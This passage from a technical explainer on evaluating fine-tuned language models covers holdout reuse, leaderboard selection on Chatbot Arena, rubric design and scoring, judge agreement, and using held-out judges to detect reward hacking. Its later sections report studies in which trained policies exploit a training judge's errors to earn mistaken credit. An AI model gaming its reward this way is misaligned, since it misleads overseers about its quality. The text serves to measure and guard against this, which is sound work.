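The errors are rarely independent. If all the checkpoints answer the same prompts, an unusually easy set raises every score together without helping one checkpoint beat another. A correlation of $\rho$ between the errors multiplies the inflation by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so at a correlation of 0.75 the best of 20 checkpoints scores only 1.7 points too high.

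Checkpoints usually differ in quality too, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. If the true differences are as large as the chance errors, about half of its lead over the average is real. Choosing the highest scorer is still sensible in that case, but its validation score tends to overstate its quality. The team can get a fair estimate by scoring the winner once on the test set. If the team dislikes the result, trains again and reuses the same test prompts, those prompts become a second validation set.

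### How repeated use compounds

The damage is worse when each decision builds on earlier scores. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed this with pure noise in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated a training set and a held-out set of 10,000 examples each. Every example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no method could predict the labels better than a coin toss. Their simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, by at least one standard deviation in each, and then let 500 of these attributes vote on each label. The vote was right more than 63 per cent of the time on both sets, but only 50 per cent of the time on fresh data.

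By chance, each selected attribute favours the correct label in the held-out set by about 0.015 of its own standard deviation. Over 500 attributes this adds up to 7.6, while the standard deviation of the sum is about 22.4. A normally distributed quantity with that mean and standard deviation is positive 63 per cent of the time, which accounts for the size of the error. A team that keeps or drops training data according to small changes in a validation score can inflate that score by chance in the same way.

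Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to reuse a held-out set safely. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst chooses something to measure, such as the share of answers that pass, and the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. It computes the average on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. It compares the difference between them with a threshold to which it has added random noise.
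3. If the difference is below the threshold, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, it returns the held-out average with some noise added, draws new noise for the threshold and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget is used up, it stops answering.

With a probability of at least $1-\beta$, every answer to $m$ questions is within $\tau$ of the true value until the budget $B$ runs out, provided that the number of held-out examples $n$ is at least of the order of

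$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2} \cdot \min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B \ln\big(\ln(m/\beta)/\tau\big)}\right\}.$$

The first factor is what $m$ questions would require if the analyst had fixed them all in advance. The second is how much that requirement grows when each question can depend on earlier answers, and it depends mainly on how often the analyst overfits. The number of questions enters almost only through a logarithm, so checks that don't overfit add little to the requirement.

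The proof for Thresholdout has large constants. For 100 questions, a budget of 10, an error of 5 points and 95 per cent confidence, it requires about 55 million held-out examples, while HealthBench has 5,000. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use. With looser settings, Thresholdout still prevented the overfitting in their noise experiment, though its answers were off by up to 4 points.

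### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, looked for a simpler rule for machine learning competitions, where participants submit again and again and watch their scores. Their algorithm publishes a new score only when it clearly beats the old record. In terms of scores between 0 and 1, where higher is better, it works like this:

1. Score the new submission on the held-out set.
2. If it beats the best published score by more than a step $\eta$, publish the new score, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$.
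3. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

Scores cannot go above 1, so there can be at most about $1/\eta$ new records. Every other submission reveals only that it did not set one. This limits how much information about the held-out set can leak out, however many submissions there are. With a suitable step, the published best score after $k$ submissions is, with high probability, within

$$O\left(\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}\right)$$

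of the true score of the best submission so far. No method can guarantee an error that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$.

The competition platform Kaggle limited how often participants could submit, but it published every score almost exactly. Blum and Hardt showed that an attacker could exploit this by submitting random answers, keeping the submissions that scored better than half and submitting their majority vote. With $k$ random submissions and $n$ hidden labels, the vote's apparent advantage over chance grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$. With 4,000 hidden labels, 400 random submissions make guesswork look about 57 per cent accurate. Under the Ladder, the same attack gained no more than the best of $k$ random submissions would by chance.

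The proven bound is again loose at realistic sizes. For 100 submissions and 5,000 prompts, it permits an error of about 19 points, even with the best choice of step. Blum and Hardt therefore recommend a version that calculates the step from the data. A new submission has to beat the best previous submission by $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the prompt-by-prompt differences between their scores. They describe this test as a heuristic, because repeated use of the data undermines its usual justification.

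Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality and found that the Ladder changed the ranking very little, because the participants had hardly overfitted. They suggest that overfitting is sometimes mild because people who use a held-out set only to check whether their latest version is well above their previous best are already following the Ladder's rule. A fine-tuning team can do the same by ignoring small improvements on its validation set.

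The rule is weaker when one participant can hold several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) derives a sample size for the Ladder that grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has a similar weakness. A company can enter many versions of a model and publish only one, even though the prompts are always new and voters do not know which models they are comparing. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private models that Meta entered between January and March 2025, before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google in the same period. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that the provider with 27 variants then published a model that ranked second.

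The size of the gain from such selection is less certain. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. LMArena objects that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ from one another, which the researchers chose.

Their experiment on the live site is more informative. They entered the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. LMArena replies that the identical model's two scores have overlapping error ranges, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but reporting only the highest of several scores inflates the result even when the scores differ only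 by noise.

LMArena estimates that selection adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The calculation used for the 20 checkpoints reconciles this with the experiment, where the identical models had error ranges of about 21 points either way. If these are 95 per cent ranges, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical models would look about 22 points too good. An inflation of 11 points from 50 models corresponds to a standard error of about 5, which a few times as many votes would give. Both measurements come from interested parties, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on it.

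LMArena also argues that the bias fades as new votes come in. It promised that when a developer tests more than 10 models in parallel, it will mark scores as provisional until the model has 2,000 fresh votes after release. Fresh votes do reduce the bias, but they remove it fully only if they replace the old ones. If 3,000 votes from before the selection stay in the average, 2,000 new ones reduce an 11-point inflation to about 6.6 points. A team that collects fresh grades for its winning checkpoint should therefore leave the validation scores out of the final figure.

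Singh and colleagues called for publication of every private score and a limit on variants, for example three at a time. The programmer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's replies on social media did not address the central point, that companies can choose their best private result and withdraw the rest. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now requires developers who release a model early on the site to confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they will release publicly. That prevents a late substitution, but readers can allow for selection only if the developer also says how many versions were tested.

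## Writing a grading rubric and applying it

Grading answers to held-out prompts requires a standard, which for open-ended questions is often a rubric. The rubric's author affects the final score by choosing what to ask for, how precisely to word it, how many points each criterion is worth and how to add the points up. The instructions given to the grader also affect the score.

### HealthBench

OpenAI published HealthBench in 2025 with 5,000 conversations, most of them synthetic. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes HealthBench, physicians listed types of situation and a language model wrote conversations to fit them. The rest came from physicians trying to provoke mistakes and from a Google collection of common health searches. A group of 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties then wrote criteria for each conversation.

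Criteria for faults carry negative points. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports a total of 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. They cover accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and whether the answer follows instructions. Several physicians validated the 34 criteria shared by a subset of 3,671 conversations. These 34 cover critical behaviour, such as sending a patient to emergency care. GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets each criterion.

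When OpenAI chose the conversations in HealthBench-Hard, leading models scored below 32 per cent on them. GPT-5 reached 67.2 per cent on the full benchmark in 2025, according to *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), which presents 80 research and business tasks with expert rubrics. Newer medical rubric sets differ from HealthBench in design. *ClinConsensus* has 2,500 cases adapted to Chinese medicine, each with exactly 30 criteria, and uses a different scoring rule.

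### Who writes the criteria

Expert criteria take a lot of work to write. For *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built rubrics for 101 questions that require long research reports. One person proposed a question with its criteria, a second revised them together with the first, and a third reviewed the result independently. The project took more than 2,800 hours and produced 2,593 criteria, or about 28 hours per question and an hour per criterion. These experts had a scientific or technical background and chose familiar topics, but they were not specialists in each one. Professionals in the field wrote the criteria for ProfBench, and reviewers still marked 41.4 per cent of them as needing improvement at some stage.

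Existing texts are a cheaper source of criteria. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ResearchQA, a set of 21,400 questions with about 7.5 criteria each, many of them drawn from survey papers by experts. A language model can also write the whole rubric, as in the training experiments by Gunjal and colleagues. But when Sharma and colleagues had a model rewrite their human-written criteria with added qualifiers and examples, agreement between model judges and people fell from between 0.72 and 0.76 to between 0.51 and 0.56, on a scale explained below. The lower range is little better than guessing. They suspect that the rewriting changed the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. Short examples that people had added to the criteria raised agreement by one to three points.

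### How specific a criterion should be

For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had 182 professionals write 1,100 tasks in law and finance and 19,356 criteria for grading the answers. Each criterion had to test one thing, be clear enough for most readers to agree on the verdict, and contain all the information needed to apply it. Together, the criteria for a task had to cover everything a perfect answer needs without counting the same mistake twice.

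For the question about the feverish baby, the criterion "gives good safety advice" would break these rules, because the grader has to know what good advice is. A grader with no medical knowledge can apply "says that a baby under three months old with a temperature of 38 °C or more needs urgent care", because the criterion includes the knowledge needed. But when criteria are this precise, the writer's mistakes become part of the standard, and a good answer that solves the problem in an unexpected way gets no credit. Akyürek and colleagues had independent experts check the finished criteria, and the experts accepted 93.9 per cent as accurate, relevant and well constructed.

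The rule that each criterion should test only one thing is hard to follow. A published PRBench task about a bank's cash reserves includes a 10-point criterion that requires the answer to state four different steps. An answer that states three of them earns no points, but would have earned most of the points if each step had its own criterion.

### Setting the weights

To weight each criterion, PRBench's writers first chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number within that level's range. The weights run from −10 to +10. Choosing the level first makes the numbers more consistent, because people agree more easily that an omission is critical than that it is worth 9 points. ResearchRubrics uses a similar scale from −5 to +5 and treats criteria weighted 4 or 5, positive or negative, as mandatory. ProfBench uses only positive weights, from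 1 to 4.

A weighted sum lets minor points make up for a major omission. In the example from the beginning, an answer that never mentions urgent care can still earn half the marks by asking for the baby's age and temperature and being well organised. *ClinConsensus* limits this by giving no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria, but an answer can reach that threshold and still miss the most important criterion.

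*PatientAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for health assistants that talk to patients, grades qualities such as brevity and clarity by level instead of adding up points. The grader gives the whole conversation a score from 1 to 5, and each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it. A conversation that fails a basic requirement therefore cannot earn a high score through its other strengths.

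### Two ways to count faults

Suppose a rubric has three criteria for content, worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and one for a fault, worth −4. For the baby, the fault might be recommending aspirin, which is unsafe for young children. An answer that meets the first two criteria but also recommends aspirin gets 5 + 3 − 4 = 4 points.

HealthBench's rule, which PRBench also follows, divides the points by the total available for content. Akyürek and colleagues propose an alternative that measures how far the answer is above the worst possible result. If $E$ is the answer's points, $P$ the total of the positive weights and $N$ the total size of the penalties, the two scores are

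$$s = \frac{E}{P} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tilde{s} = \frac{E + N}{P + N}.$$

The answer gets 4/10 = 0.40 under HealthBench's rule and 8/14 = 0.57 under the alternative, which gives credit for every fault avoided.

| Answer | HealthBench's rule | Credit for avoided faults |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the first two criteria, no fault | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Meets the first two criteria, commits the fault | 0.40 | 0.57 |
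| Empty | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Commits the fault and meets nothing else | −0.40 | 0.00 |

Under HealthBench's rule, a single answer can score below zero. Only the average over all prompts cannot fall below zero, so a harmful answer's negative score can offset part of a good answer's score.

On any one prompt, the two rules rank answers identically, because $\tilde{s}$ is $s$ multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. The choice also doesn't affect training with GRPO, because both constants drop out of the advantages. Setting negative scores to zero for individual answers would break this equivalence. The training reward that Mahmoud and colleagues define is algebraically the same as the alternative rule. All the weights in their data were positive, though, so in their experiments both rules give the share of points earned.

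The rules can rank versions of an assistant differently when scores are averaged over different prompts. Suppose that a second prompt has 10 points for content and no fault criteria. One version stops recommending aspirin on the first prompt. Another keeps recommending it but meets an extra 3-point criterion on the second prompt. Under HealthBench's rule, the first improvement adds 0.40 to its prompt's score and the second adds 0.30, so the safer version ranks higher. With credit for avoided faults, the first improvement adds only 0.29, so the version that still recommends aspirin ranks higher.

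HealthBench's rule therefore encourages a team to remove faults and gives no credit for saying nothing. Under the alternative, an assistant that refuses every question like the one about the baby still averages 0.29, which makes refusal look better than it is. *PatientAgentBench* has a similar problem, because the grader must give 4 out of 5 when a conversation is too short to assess.

The alternative works better when rubrics differ in their wording. If a rubric's author changes "recommends aspirin" at −4 to "does not recommend aspirin" at +4, the same answer's score rises from 0.40 to 0.57 under HealthBench's rule but stays at 0.57 under the alternative. Akyürek and colleagues use the alternative to compare categories of criteria, because for some prompts a category contains only faults and HealthBench's rule would divide by zero. For the overall score, they keep HealthBench's rule and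 ask rubric writers to describe the presence of a feature rather than its absence.

### Applying the rubric

PRBench and ProfBench both have the judge grade one criterion at a time. Grading one answer to each HealthBench prompt this way would take roughly 50,000 calls to the judge, compared with 5,000 if each call covered all of a prompt's criteria. But when a language model grades several criteria in one call, each verdict can depend on the earlier ones, so a generous early verdict may influence the rest. Separate calls prevent this but resend the same answer many times, although Wang, Jung and colleagues note that reusing stored input can cut the bill to as little as a tenth.

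ProfBench gives its judge the answer and the criterion but not the original question, which might distract the judge. This works only if each criterion contains everything the judge needs. A criterion such as "Answers the user's main question" would be impossible to grade without seeing the question.

Many graders write an explanation before the verdict, so that the verdict can draw on it. In the experiment on tuned rubrics described below, the judge had to output its verdict first, so its reason could only justify a decision already made. Results from ProfBench suggest that reasoning first helps slightly. Wang, Jung and colleagues ran four models as judges with and without written reasoning. With reasoning, agreement with the experts rose by about 1 to 2 points on a 100-point scale for three models and fell by 1.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning added 2.1 points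 and raised the cost of a full run from $1.87 to $7.92.

Reasoning may help more with criteria that require several checks, such as whether an answer rounds every stock price to two decimal places. On style criteria like this one, GPT-5's agreement rose from 64.8 to 79.4 points when it reasoned a little instead of hardly at all. Only 3 per cent of ProfBench's criteria concern style, so this result is based on few cases.

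The judge also needs rules for criteria with several parts. Normally every part must hold, so an answer that asks only for the baby's age does not meet "asks for the baby's age and temperature". Weaker judges often give credit anyway. For negative criteria, the instructions must say that "met" means the fault is present. A judge that takes "met" as praise may mark "recommends aspirin" as met when a safe answer doesn't recommend it.

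Grading the same answers again shows how much the verdicts vary by chance. With random sampling turned off, GPT-4.1's agreement with the ProfBench experts changed by at most 0.2 points over three runs. The answers vary more. When a model answered each task 16 times, its overall score typically had a standard deviation of about 1 point. A team with a reliable judge therefore learns more from grading new answers than from regrading old ones.

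### How far graders agree

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of verdicts on which two graders match. It is misleading when most criteria have the same verdict, because a grader that always gives the common one looks accurate without reading anything. Researchers therefore use two other measures. The F1 score for a verdict is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict) and recall (how many of the true cases it finds). Macro F1 averages this over "met" and "not met", so both count equally. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

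$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of matching verdicts and $p_e$ the share that chance would produce. A kappa of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Rubric set | Model judges against people (macro F1) | Experts against each other |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.71 | – |
| PRBench | 0.77 to 0.80 | macro F1 0.81, kappa 0.59 |
| ProfBench | up to 0.79 | kappa 0.91 |
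| ResearchRubrics | 0.72 to 0.76 | – |

The HealthBench figure is the one Sharma and colleagues cite. In PRBench, experts and models graded answers to 101 tasks. GPT-4.1 had a kappa of 0.61 with the experts, about the same as the 0.59 between experts, so it could replace one of them without much loss. Agreement between experts is not a very high standard here, because if half of the criteria were met, a kappa of 0.59 would mean that two experts disagree on about one criterion in five.

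ProfBench's experts disagreed far less: their kappa of 0.91 implies, by the same calculation, disagreement on about one criterion in 23. This is probably partly because many of the criteria are about whether the answer states a particular fact. The best judge on these tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still fell well short of the experts, so ambiguous criteria cannot explain all of the lower agreement elsewhere.

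Sharma and colleagues also tested a third verdict, "partially satisfied", worth half the points. Macro F1 fell to between 0.53 and 0.57, and they conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity. But guessing also scores lower with three verdicts, about 0.33 instead of 0.50 if the verdicts are equally common. Relative to these baselines, the judges did almost equally well with two verdicts and with three.

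A judge's mistakes on single criteria can cancel out in an average. ProfBench's final judge disagreed with the experts on many verdicts, yet its overall scores for three models were within 0.7 to 1.3 points of those from human grading. But nobody had trained those models against the judge, and after such training the mistakes would no longer cancel out.

### Overall scores and pairwise choices

An evaluator can also do without criteria and have the grader either give each answer a single mark or choose the better of two answers. Both methods save the work of writing a rubric and let the grader respond to faults that no criterion mentions.

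Suppose a team wants to compare 20 checkpoints on 1,000 prompts. Giving each response an overall mark takes 20,000 grader calls. Comparing each checkpoint with the starting model also takes 20,000, or 40,000 if the grader sees every pair in both orders, which is advisable because judges are sensitive to position. Comparing every checkpoint with every other would take 190,000. A rubric with 11 criteria per prompt takes 220,000 calls. At the 0.3 cents per verdict that GPT-4.1 cost on ProfBench, that is about $660, compared with $60 for overall marks. The team would also have to write 11,000 criteria, which would take about 11,000 hours at the pace of ResearchRubrics. Rubrics are therefore more reasonable for a test that a team will use for years than for a single comparison.

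Akyürek and colleagues argue that preference rankings are coarse, noisy and hard to interpret. A developer cannot tell from a 60 per cent win rate what to fix, whereas a rubric can show that a model gives correct legal advice but misses deadlines. Rubric verdicts are also easier to audit, because a second reader can check one statement against the answer.

The agreement figures above concern single criteria, so they do not show that rubrics identify the better answer more reliably. Graders can agree on every criterion even when the total score does not reflect an important difference between answers. For example, the rubrics that Zhang and colleagues tested often did not distinguish the better of two strong answers. When two checkpoints are of similar quality, a pairwise choice may well be more sensitive, and the rubric can then help explain the result.

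### Rubrics tuned to match labels

Some researchers treat the wording of a rubric as something to optimise. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, did this for a judge of agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. Most of their evidence comes from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service in which a program checks whether the final database is correct. This gives each attempt a true label of success or failure. Their method works as follows:

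1. A judge with a generic, hand-written rubric grades labelled attempts from the training set.
2. A language model reads the attempts that the judge got wrong, together with their true labels, and rewrites the rubric.
3. The judge grades a validation set with the new wording, and promising versions join a pool for further rewriting.
4. The version with the highest validation score becomes the final rubric, which the judge applies to the test set without access to the labels.

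The judge never changes. Quinn and colleagues split the attempts by task, with 85 for training, 26 for validation and 62 for testing, so no task appeared in more than one set.

On the validation set, the number of correct verdicts rose from 17 to 20 out of 26, or 11.5 points. On the test set, it rose from 45 to 48 out of 62, or 4.8 points. Choosing the best of six rubrics on the validation set could explain much of the difference between these gains. With only 26 cases, the standard error of a score is about 9 points. If the six rubrics were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would overstate that rubric's accuracy by about 12 points on average. The expected overstatement is somewhat smaller here because all six were tested on the same cases.

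The two judges gave different verdicts on three test cases, and the one with the tuned rubric was right on all three. If neither rubric were better, three disagreements would all favour the same rubric one time in four. Quinn and colleagues accept that the gain in accuracy is not statistically significant and emphasise over-crediting instead. The judge with the generic rubric passed 9 of the 52 failed attempts, and the judge with the tuned rubric passed 6. That is a third fewer, though they describe it as roughly half as many, and the difference comes from the same three cases.

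Neither judge was much use on this test. With the tuned rubric, the judge marked only 2 of the 10 successful attempts as successful, and its kappa was 0.09. A judge that marked every attempt as a failure would have been right 84 per cent of the time and would never have over-credited an attempt. The judge had only seven billion parameters, so a stronger model might make better use of a tuned rubric.

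Judges tuned by hand also need a separate test. Wang, Jung and colleagues noticed that their judge did better with more reasoning on physics, chemistry and style criteria, and with less on the others. When they set the reasoning effort accordingly, their combined measure of agreement and even-handedness rose from 76.7 to 78.2. They chose the settings and measured the gain on the same half of ProfBench, so the gain is probably somewhat too high. The private half could provide a clean check.

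A team that tunes its rubric has to divide its labelled answers into training, validation and test sets, just as it divides its prompts. All of these answers should come from prompts outside the policy's test set, since otherwise the team would be adjusting the rubric to the answers it is about to grade. Some should come from late in the policy's training, because a rubric tuned only on early answers has not been adjusted for habits the policy learned later.

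## Grading with a judge that took no part in training

An evaluation can use new prompts and a careful rubric but the same judge as training. Adding a second judge, whose scores are not used to train the policy, can show when the first judge's scores no longer reflect quality.

### Two early versions

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic used this design in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained the policy against one reward model and used the other, the test model, only to score the policy's answers. The two models' scores agreed closely at first, but later in training the test model's scores were lower, which suggests that the policy had learned to exploit errors specific to the reward model it was trained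 against. Larger reward models, with up to 52 billion parameters, were more robust than smaller ones.

Splitting the comparisons this way exposes errors that depend on which ones a reward model was trained on. Both models would still learn a preference that runs through all the comparisons, such as one for long answers, so the split does not expose it.

OpenAI tested InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow users' instructions, with new human judges rather than a different model. About 40 contractors had written and ranked answers for its training, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Other labellers, who had supplied no training data, then compared the finished models. They preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the contractors did.

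Ouyang and colleagues also divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted 72.4 per cent of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and 69.6 per cent of those made by the group left out. The 2.8-point drop is small compared with the disagreement between labellers, since training labellers agreed with each other on only 72.6 per cent of comparisons.

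Human graders of this kind work well for a finished model, but they are too slow and expensive for dozens of checkpoints. Recent experiments therefore use a stronger model as the second judge, much as Gao and colleagues did with their gold reward model.

### The procedure

The current version has five steps:

1. Before training, choose the evaluation judge. Fix its model version, grading instructions and settings, and set aside prompts for it. A team that chooses the judge afterwards can pick one that happens to favour its model.
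2. Take every reward from the training judge. Keep the evaluation judge's scores out of the updates and out of decisions about which training data to keep.
3. At regular intervals, have the policy answer the evaluation prompts, and give both judges the same answers with the same rubric.
4. Plot both scores over the course of training, and look for a point after which the training judge's score keeps rising while the evaluation judge's score falls.
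5. Save every answer and every verdict, so that people can read the answers later and another judge can regrade them.

Because the training judge and the held-out judge grade the same answers against the same rubric, any difference between their scores comes from the judges. Yang and colleagues compared the two scores every 20 training steps. They also recorded the share of criteria that only the training judge marked as met, and the policy's reward on its training prompts. They used the reward to check whether their remedy for reward hacking merely slowed training, which would also delay the decline in the held-out judge's score.

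### What a fixed bias cannot do

Two judges can differ widely even if no policy has learned to exploit either of them. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, a method for rewriting vague prompts so that a rubric can grade them, compared several judges with human labels on 100 verdicts. Their training judge, Qwen3-235B, wrongly marked 16 criteria as met and wrongly rejected 1. Their evaluation judge, Claude Sonnet 4, wrongly marked 1 as met and wrongly rejected 13. On these identical answers, the training judge therefore passed 27 more criteria than the evaluation judge. (The human annotators could see the judges' verdicts, so they may have agreed with them too readily.)

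The earlier formula, which splits a judge's score into true quality, bias and noise, shows why a fixed difference like this cannot make the curves move in opposite directions. With the noise averaged out, and with $q_t$ for the quality at step $t$ and $b_T$ and $b_E$ for the biases of the training and evaluation judges, the scores are

$$T_t = q_t + b_T \qquad \text{and} \qquad E_t = q_t + b_E.$$

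If each judge's bias is constant, it cancels when we subtract an early score from a later one, so both judges' scores change by exactly as much as the true quality. A difference in scale cannot reverse the direction of change either. If one judge gives half a point wherever the other gives a whole one, the gap between their scores grows as quality improves, but both scores still rise.

For one score to rise while the other falls, at least one judge's bias has to change during training. In reward hacking, $b_T$ grows because the policy's answers show more of a feature that the training judge wrongly rewards. The scores can also diverge this way if $b_E$ falls. Suppose the true quality rises from 50 to 55 while the answers become much longer, and the evaluation judge starts deducting 10 points for length. A perfectly accurate training judge's score would rise from 50 to 55 and the evaluation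 judge's would fall from 50 to 45, even though the policy had improved.

Yang and colleagues concede that their curves alone cannot rule out the possibility that the evaluation judge's errors change as the policy changes, so they also checked which criteria the two judges disagreed on and how the answers had changed. A team can go further by having people grade a sample of answers from before and after the point where the curves separate.

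### New credit that a panel rejects

Mahmoud and colleagues used three evaluation judges from different companies: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They trained a seven-billion-parameter policy on medical prompts and, in separate runs, on science prompts. For each subject, they used a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, in one run and a strong one, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, in another, with otherwise identical training settings. Every 25 steps, they graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts.

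A total score mixes real progress with mistaken credit. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria that the policy had just begun to satisfy according to the training judge. Let $N_{i,k}^{(t)}$ be 1 if the training judge marks criterion $k$ for prompt $i$ as met at checkpoint $t$ but did not at the previous checkpoint. Let $U_{i,k}^{(t)}$ be 1 if all three panel judges reject the criterion at checkpoint $t$. With $w_{i,k}$ as the criterion's weight, the exploitation rate is

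$$\frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}^{(t)}\, U_{i,k}^{(t)}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}^{(t)}},$$

the share of newly earned credit that the whole panel considers wrong. Suppose that, between two checkpoints, the training judge starts to credit an answer about a feverish baby for asking the baby's age and temperature (weight 3) and for being well organised (weight 2). If the panel unanimously rejects only the second credit, the rate for this prompt is 2/5, or 40 per cent.

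| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training (%) | Exploitation rate during training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9 | rose from 39 to 65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8 | rose from 63 to 75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1 | 15 to 21, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1 | 19 to 28, no upward trend |

By the end of medical training under the weak judge, about two thirds of the newly earned credit was wrong according to all three panel judges. The result did not depend on policy size. With policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, this share again began near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points, although the larger policies also earned higher panel scores.

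Part of such a rise could come from how the rate is defined. Once a policy runs out of criteria it can actually meet, mistaken credits make up a larger share of new credits even if they are no more frequent. A criterion that the policy loses and regains also counts as new again. It therefore helps to check the panel's own score too. In the medical run under the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 24.6 per cent to 37.9 per cent by step 250 and fell to 36.0 per cent by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. Real progress had stopped, and most of the later reward was for something else.

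The rates under the strong judge are harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject. The strong training judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members. In medicine, its macro F1 was 80.2, compared with 79.7 to 80.9 for the panel members and 76.3 for the weak judge. So when the panel rejects 15 to 21 per cent of the strong judge's new credits, some of the mistakes may be the panel's. The experts labelled answers from older OpenAI models, so nobody has checked the panel on answers from late in this training.

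The medical runs were also tested on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, with GPT-4.1 grading the answers against physicians' criteria. The score of the model trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4 per cent to 29.3 per cent at step 200, then fell to 27.7 per cent by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues put the loss at a quarter of the earlier gain, but their published scores work out to about 19 per cent. The model trained with the strong judge reached 31.9 per cent at step 350 and ended at 31.6 per cent. The decline under the weak judge is small and comes from a single run, but it appears with different prompts, criteria and graders.

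Two accurate judges with the same rubric can both reward answers that are worse in ways the rubric leaves out, so a strong judge is not enough. Mahmoud and colleagues found this when they removed the rubric.

### Three kinds of mistaken credit

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit and the whole panel refused it. The weak judge produced about seven times as many as the strong one. GPT-5.4 described in one sentence why each verdict was wrong, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size:

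- **Partial credit for a criterion with several parts (36.0 per cent).** This is the mistake of accepting an answer that asks for the baby's age but not the temperature.
- **Credit for something the answer only implies (34.6 per cent).** The criterion requires a statement that a high temperature in a very young baby is an emergency. The answer says that young babies can become ill quickly, and the judge fills in the rest.
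- **Credit for the right topic (29.4 per cent).** The criterion requires a specific claim about when to seek care, and the judge accepts a general passage about fever and hospitals.

The proportions hardly changed between subjects, between judges or during training. The policy made the same kinds of error more often, with no new kinds appearing. Since GPT-5.4 was also on the panel, this classification assumes that the panel was right.

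Better instructions alone are unlikely to prevent these errors, because the judges' instructions already required an answer to meet every part of a criterion. Criteria that test only one thing, as PRBench's rules require, might help more, because in almost a third of all cases the judge accepted one required element and overlooked another.

### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that needs no second judge. They compared how the policy writes when it can see the rubric with how it writes when it cannot:

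1. For each of 300 evaluation prompts $x$, they put the rubric $C$ into the policy's instructions and sampled ten answers $y$.
2. They calculated the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) that the policy assigns to each answer when it sees the rubric, $\ell(y \mid x, C)$.
3. They calculated the same average when the policy sees only the prompt, $\ell(y \mid x)$.
4. They averaged the difference,

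$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big[\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, C)\big].$$

This "self-internalization gap" is normally negative, because the answers are more probable when the policy is given the rubric. As the gap approaches zero, the policy's answers without the rubric become similar to those it would write with it.

Before training, the policy scored 75 per cent with the panel in medicine when the policy could see the rubric and 25 per cent when it could not. Its score with the rubric stayed between 75 and 83 per cent throughout the weak-judge run, so $\Delta$ measures the distance to a fairly steady target.

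In all four runs, $\Delta$ correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. In medical training under the weak judge, stopping at the peak of $\Delta$ would have lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score at any of the three policy sizes, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the peak of the training judge's score.

These results are encouraging, but they come from one family of policies, with one run per setting. The signal is easy to obtain because the policy does its own scoring. But the scoring uses the same rubric as training, so it can only indicate how well the policy has learned that rubric, not whether the rubric is missing a criterion.

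### Two curves under Rubric Dropout

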